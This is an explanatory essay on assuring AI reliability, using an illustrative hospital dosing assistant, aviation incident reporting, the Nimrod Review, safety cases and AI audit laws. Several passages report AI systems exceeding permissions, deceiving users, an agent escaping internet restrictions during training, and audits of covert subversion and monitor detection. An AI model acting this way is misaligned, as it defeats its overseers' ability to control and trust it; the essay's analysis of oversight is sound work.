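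Model updates are a more frequent problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair to a program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the fault could make the program. To regain confidence, testers have to watch the repaired program run for a long time. Replacing a language model changes far more than a repair does. If the hospital counts only real questions, at 400 a day, and the supplier updates the model every 30 days, each version will answer 12,000 questions. Even if every answer is right, the bound for any one version never gets below about 1 in 4,000. The record of earlier versions still counts as prior evidence, but how much weight to give it is a matter of judgement.

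A test can also provide much less evidence than its number of questions suggests if many errors share a cause. Suppose 30,000 questions cover 300 drugs in 100 different wordings, and most errors come from misreading a drug's formulary page. The extra wordings then add almost no evidence. The hospital has in effect tested 300 pages, so the bound on the error rate is about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The testers would need questions about more drugs to lower it.

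## Whether audits and safety cases make systems more reliable

By the time a hospital has checked 30,000 answers from the dosing assistant, the supplier may have replaced the model. The hospital might instead hope that the assistant's links and logs will make it more reliable in use. The argument is that records let people find errors, people correct the errors they find, and makers take more care when they know somebody may catch their mistakes. All figures about the assistant are again illustrative.

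### How much error a check removes

A simple model covers the first two steps:

remaining error = original error × (1 − share checked × share detected × share corrected).

Suppose 5% of answers contain an error. Nurses check 20% of answers against the linked page, notice 70% of the errors in those answers and correct 90% of the errors they notice. They therefore correct 12.6% of all errors (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9), which lowers the error rate from 5% to about 4.4%.

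The reduction can't be larger than the smallest of the three shares. Even if nurses noticed and corrected every error in the answers they checked, 4% of all answers would still be wrong. If they checked every answer but were no better at noticing or correcting errors, the error rate would fall to about 1.9%.

The model assumes that nurses check right and wrong answers equally often. A pharmacist who reviews only the riskiest drugs might look at 20% of answers and cover 60% of the errors, which would leave 3.1% of answers wrong. Nurses who open a link only when a dose looks odd will miss the errors that look plausible.

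The model also treats each error as a separate event, but correcting one formulary page can improve every later answer drawn from it. If a monthly review removed 12.6% of the remaining errors, the error rate would fall from 5% to about 1% in a year. This estimate is optimistic, because people tend to find frequent faults first and each update to the AI model can add new ones.

### What citations do to readers

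People may check only a very small share of answers. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people online, asked each to put ten questions to a chatbot and had them rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five. As citations, some got the top results of a web search for the answer, and others got web addresses left over from earlier participants' questions.

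People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one. According to the abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the detailed results are less clear. People trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones. When they had checked a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If random citations do raise trust, they probably do so among people who never check them.

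People checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see a web address, so the share who opened and read a page was probably lower. People who checked also gave lower ratings, but the experiment can't show whether checking reduced their trust or doubt made them check.

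The participants chose their own questions in March 2024 and had little to lose from a wrong answer. A nurse about to give an injection has more reason to open the link but may have less time to do so.

The links could do harm if nurses trust the assistant more and so check fewer doses themselves. Suppose nurses looked up 30% of doses when the assistant had no links, and look up only 20% now. With the same rates of detection and correction, the remaining error would be 4.1% without links and 4.4% with them. Ding and Facciani's group didn't test whether citations reduce other checks, so a hospital would have to measure this itself.

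### Incident reporting in aviation

Aviation has the best-known example of records that lead to corrections. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own crews, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

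The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and near misses to it. NASA's analysts remove names, look for hazards and send alerts to the organisations that can fix them.

People are willing to report because NASA has no power to punish them and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Since the system collects near misses, analysts can learn about a hazard before it kills anyone and warn all airlines about a mistake made at one.

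It is hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented. Fatal accidents on US airlines have become far rarer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. After the Dulles crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The case for incident reporting therefore rests mainly on specific hazards that reports revealed.

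A hospital could copy much of this. Nurses could report near misses with the assistant to someone other than their manager, a pharmacist could look for the cause, and the maker could warn every hospital that uses the same version. The assistant's log would help trace the cause, but it wouldn't show that a nurse had nearly given the wrong dose.

### Whether people act on what they find

AI companies have a mixed record of acting on safety warnings. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, reports that two employees emailed executives with worries about how the company monitored its newest models during testing. According to the report, the executives ignored them, and months later OpenAI's models attacked other organisations. But OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model exceeded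 its permissions and deceived users more than its predecessor had.

People also have to feel safe reporting problems. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that fear and unclear rules were now hindering safety work and weakening outside accountability. OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

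Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who can't tell which disclosures are allowed may report less. The FAA avoids much of this problem by publishing the conditions under which it waives a penalty.

Finding and fixing errors also works only if people can survive the errors. The Business Times' *'Time for trial and error is over'* reports the resignation of David Robinson, who had overseen safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches. He criticised the company's reliance on "iterative deployment", in which it releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Robinson's objection is strongest for failures that could do immense damage the first time they happen. Most of the dosing assistant's errors are smaller, and many come with near misses, but a hospital still can't accept a first overdose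 as a way to learn.

### Whether scrutiny makes makers more careful

Experimental evidence for the third step comes from factories, not AI companies. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared this arrangement with a new one. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements.

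Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true level was usually higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of causation than a comparison between audited and unaudited companies.

The experiment supports a qualified version of the argument, because scrutiny changed the plants' behaviour when the auditors had reason to tell the truth. But those auditors could also measure pollution directly, and an auditor who only checked that the dosing assistant's logs were complete would put less pressure on its maker.

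### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers usually divide a safety case into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the maker claims that no more than 1 in 10,000 answers on the adult wards contains a wrong dose. Its evidence is a test of 30,000 questions that produced no wrong doses. The maker argues that this result supports the claimed rate, provided that the test resembled real use and the model hasn't changed since.

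A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. The claim might be false, the evidence might be unsound, or the evidence might be good but not support the claim. The maker's case has at least four defeaters.

| Defeater | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| The test used weights in kilograms, but one ward stores them in pounds | Weigh a sample of patients on every ward and compare the records |
| The supplier has updated the model since the test | Repeat the test on the new version |
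| The software that scored the answers confuses milligrams with micrograms | Plant errors of that kind and count how many it catches |
| Nurses ask about drugs that the test left out | Compare the test with a month of real questions |

A safety case considers defeaters, which are reasons its argument might fail, while a folder of test results need not. The folder could contain all 30,000 answers even if nobody had asked how the wards record weights.

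Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why safety cases are harder to write for AI. Traditional safety cases assume precise specifications and stable designs. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and an outside supplier may change the model without notice. There may also be no agreed standard for correct answers, so developers often argue that a system is "no worse" than existing practice, even if nobody ever certified that practice. For example, the maker could compare the assistant with nurses looking up doses by hand, but the hospital may never have measured how often nurses get doses wrong.

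Lee and colleagues recommend linking the claims in a safety case to measurements of the running system. A hospital could then suspend the claim about wrong doses as soon as the supplier changed the model, without waiting for an annual review.

### The Nimrod Review

A safety case can also give people confidence in a dangerous system. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, had been engaged to advise on it independently.

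Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people who prepared the actual safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet the project went ahead as if the work were essentially complete.

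A clean safety record was weak evidence of safety, because the fire risk had been present for years. Having an outside adviser didn't make the safety case reliable either, since an independent reviewer can add confidence without checking much. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them short and clear, so that people would think about what could go wrong.

Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias and tend to look for evidence that supports their view. She proposed that analysts instead try to show that the system is unsafe. She also observed that most writing on safety cases explains how to prepare them or offers opinions, and little of it tests whether they work.

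Bloomfield and Rushby still support such arguments, which they call assurance cases. To counter bias, their method for writing these cases, Assurance 2.0, requires writers to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. The writers record each doubt beside the step it affects. They then have to refute it, change the case, or acknowledge it as a remaining doubt and explain why it is tolerable.

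This answers part of Leveson's criticism, since it gives people a reason to look for faults and lets a reader see which ones they considered. The Nimrod's open hazards would have been hard to overlook if each had blocked a step in the argument. But no method can guarantee that the list of defeaters is complete. A team that believes its system is safe may also record only the doubts it can easily refute, so someone outside the team should add to the list.

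### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most safety cases concern whether to put a system into use. In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed something similar for training, days after reporting that an agent in training had got past its internet restrictions. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a leading model learns by earning rewards for success at tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because the complexity that emerges with each new level of ability makes it hard to match the standards of aviation and nuclear power.

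*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing a safety case. Once the case is complete, another team member writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in it and estimates the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to be ready to pause the affected runs.

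The dissent report is a search for defeaters, and requiring a response makes the report harder to ignore. Its main weakness is that the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes work for the company that wants to train the model.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is the reliance on a list of risks, which may omit the one that matters. He would also count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. Aviation's practice of collecting reports of near misses supports this view.

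By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to public release. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to escape its training environments, which could reveal defeaters to the claim that the environments are isolated. OpenAI says these requirements have slowed its releases, which suggests that they affect decisions but doesn't show that the released models fail less often.

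### What an outside auditor certifies

An outsider might catch what a company's own dissenters miss, depending on what the audit covers. For the dosing assistant, an auditor could certify any of these:

- Documents exist. The maker has a written test plan and a safety case.
- The maker followed its procedures. It ran every test in the plan and had a pharmacist approve each update.
- The system performs. Wrong doses on the wards are below the stated rate.

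A maker can ignore its plan, or follow a plan whose tests are too easy to reveal the system's errors. A certificate that the plan exists, or that the maker followed it, is therefore only indirect evidence of reliability. Only a certificate of how the system itself performs is direct evidence, and it is the hardest of the three to support.

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act requires large developers of the most capable models to hire an independent auditor every year. These developers must also publish and follow a framework that covers subjects including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

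The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that the audits will start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Auditors will see unredacted documents and report whether the developer substantially complied. Another firm, Cooley (2026), describes the law as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes operate as intended.

Illinois therefore requires auditors to check documents and procedures. An audit might uncover a dangerous model, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to certify how often a model fails. Each developer also writes the framework that the auditor judges it against. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Act has rules on auditors' independence and experience. Because the developer still chooses the auditor, the Gujarat experiment suggests that these rules will matter a great deal.

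California's two laws of September 2026 are aimed more at building a profession of AI auditors. SB 813 gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations", according to the legislature's summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These bodies must have expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing how to measure them. Their work could include certifying performance, but the framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

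An early draft of SB 813 would also have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless a person injured by the model showed otherwise. This presumption would have rewarded developers for seeking certification, but it would also have made a weak certificate valuable to them. The summary of the final law does not include it.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those terms concern a company's procedures more than how its models perform.

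OpenAI linked the accord to agreements it signed on 16 November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks the agreements may satisfy the accord but fall short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Apollo's assignment goes beyond procedures to whether models covertly work against their developers. Its six-person team is to spend four months testing four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

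The assessment's scope was disputed within weeks. On 5 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had accused OpenAI of limiting the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo might still find out whether that part of training rewarded subversion, but it could not confirm that OpenAI's models haven't attempted subversion in use.
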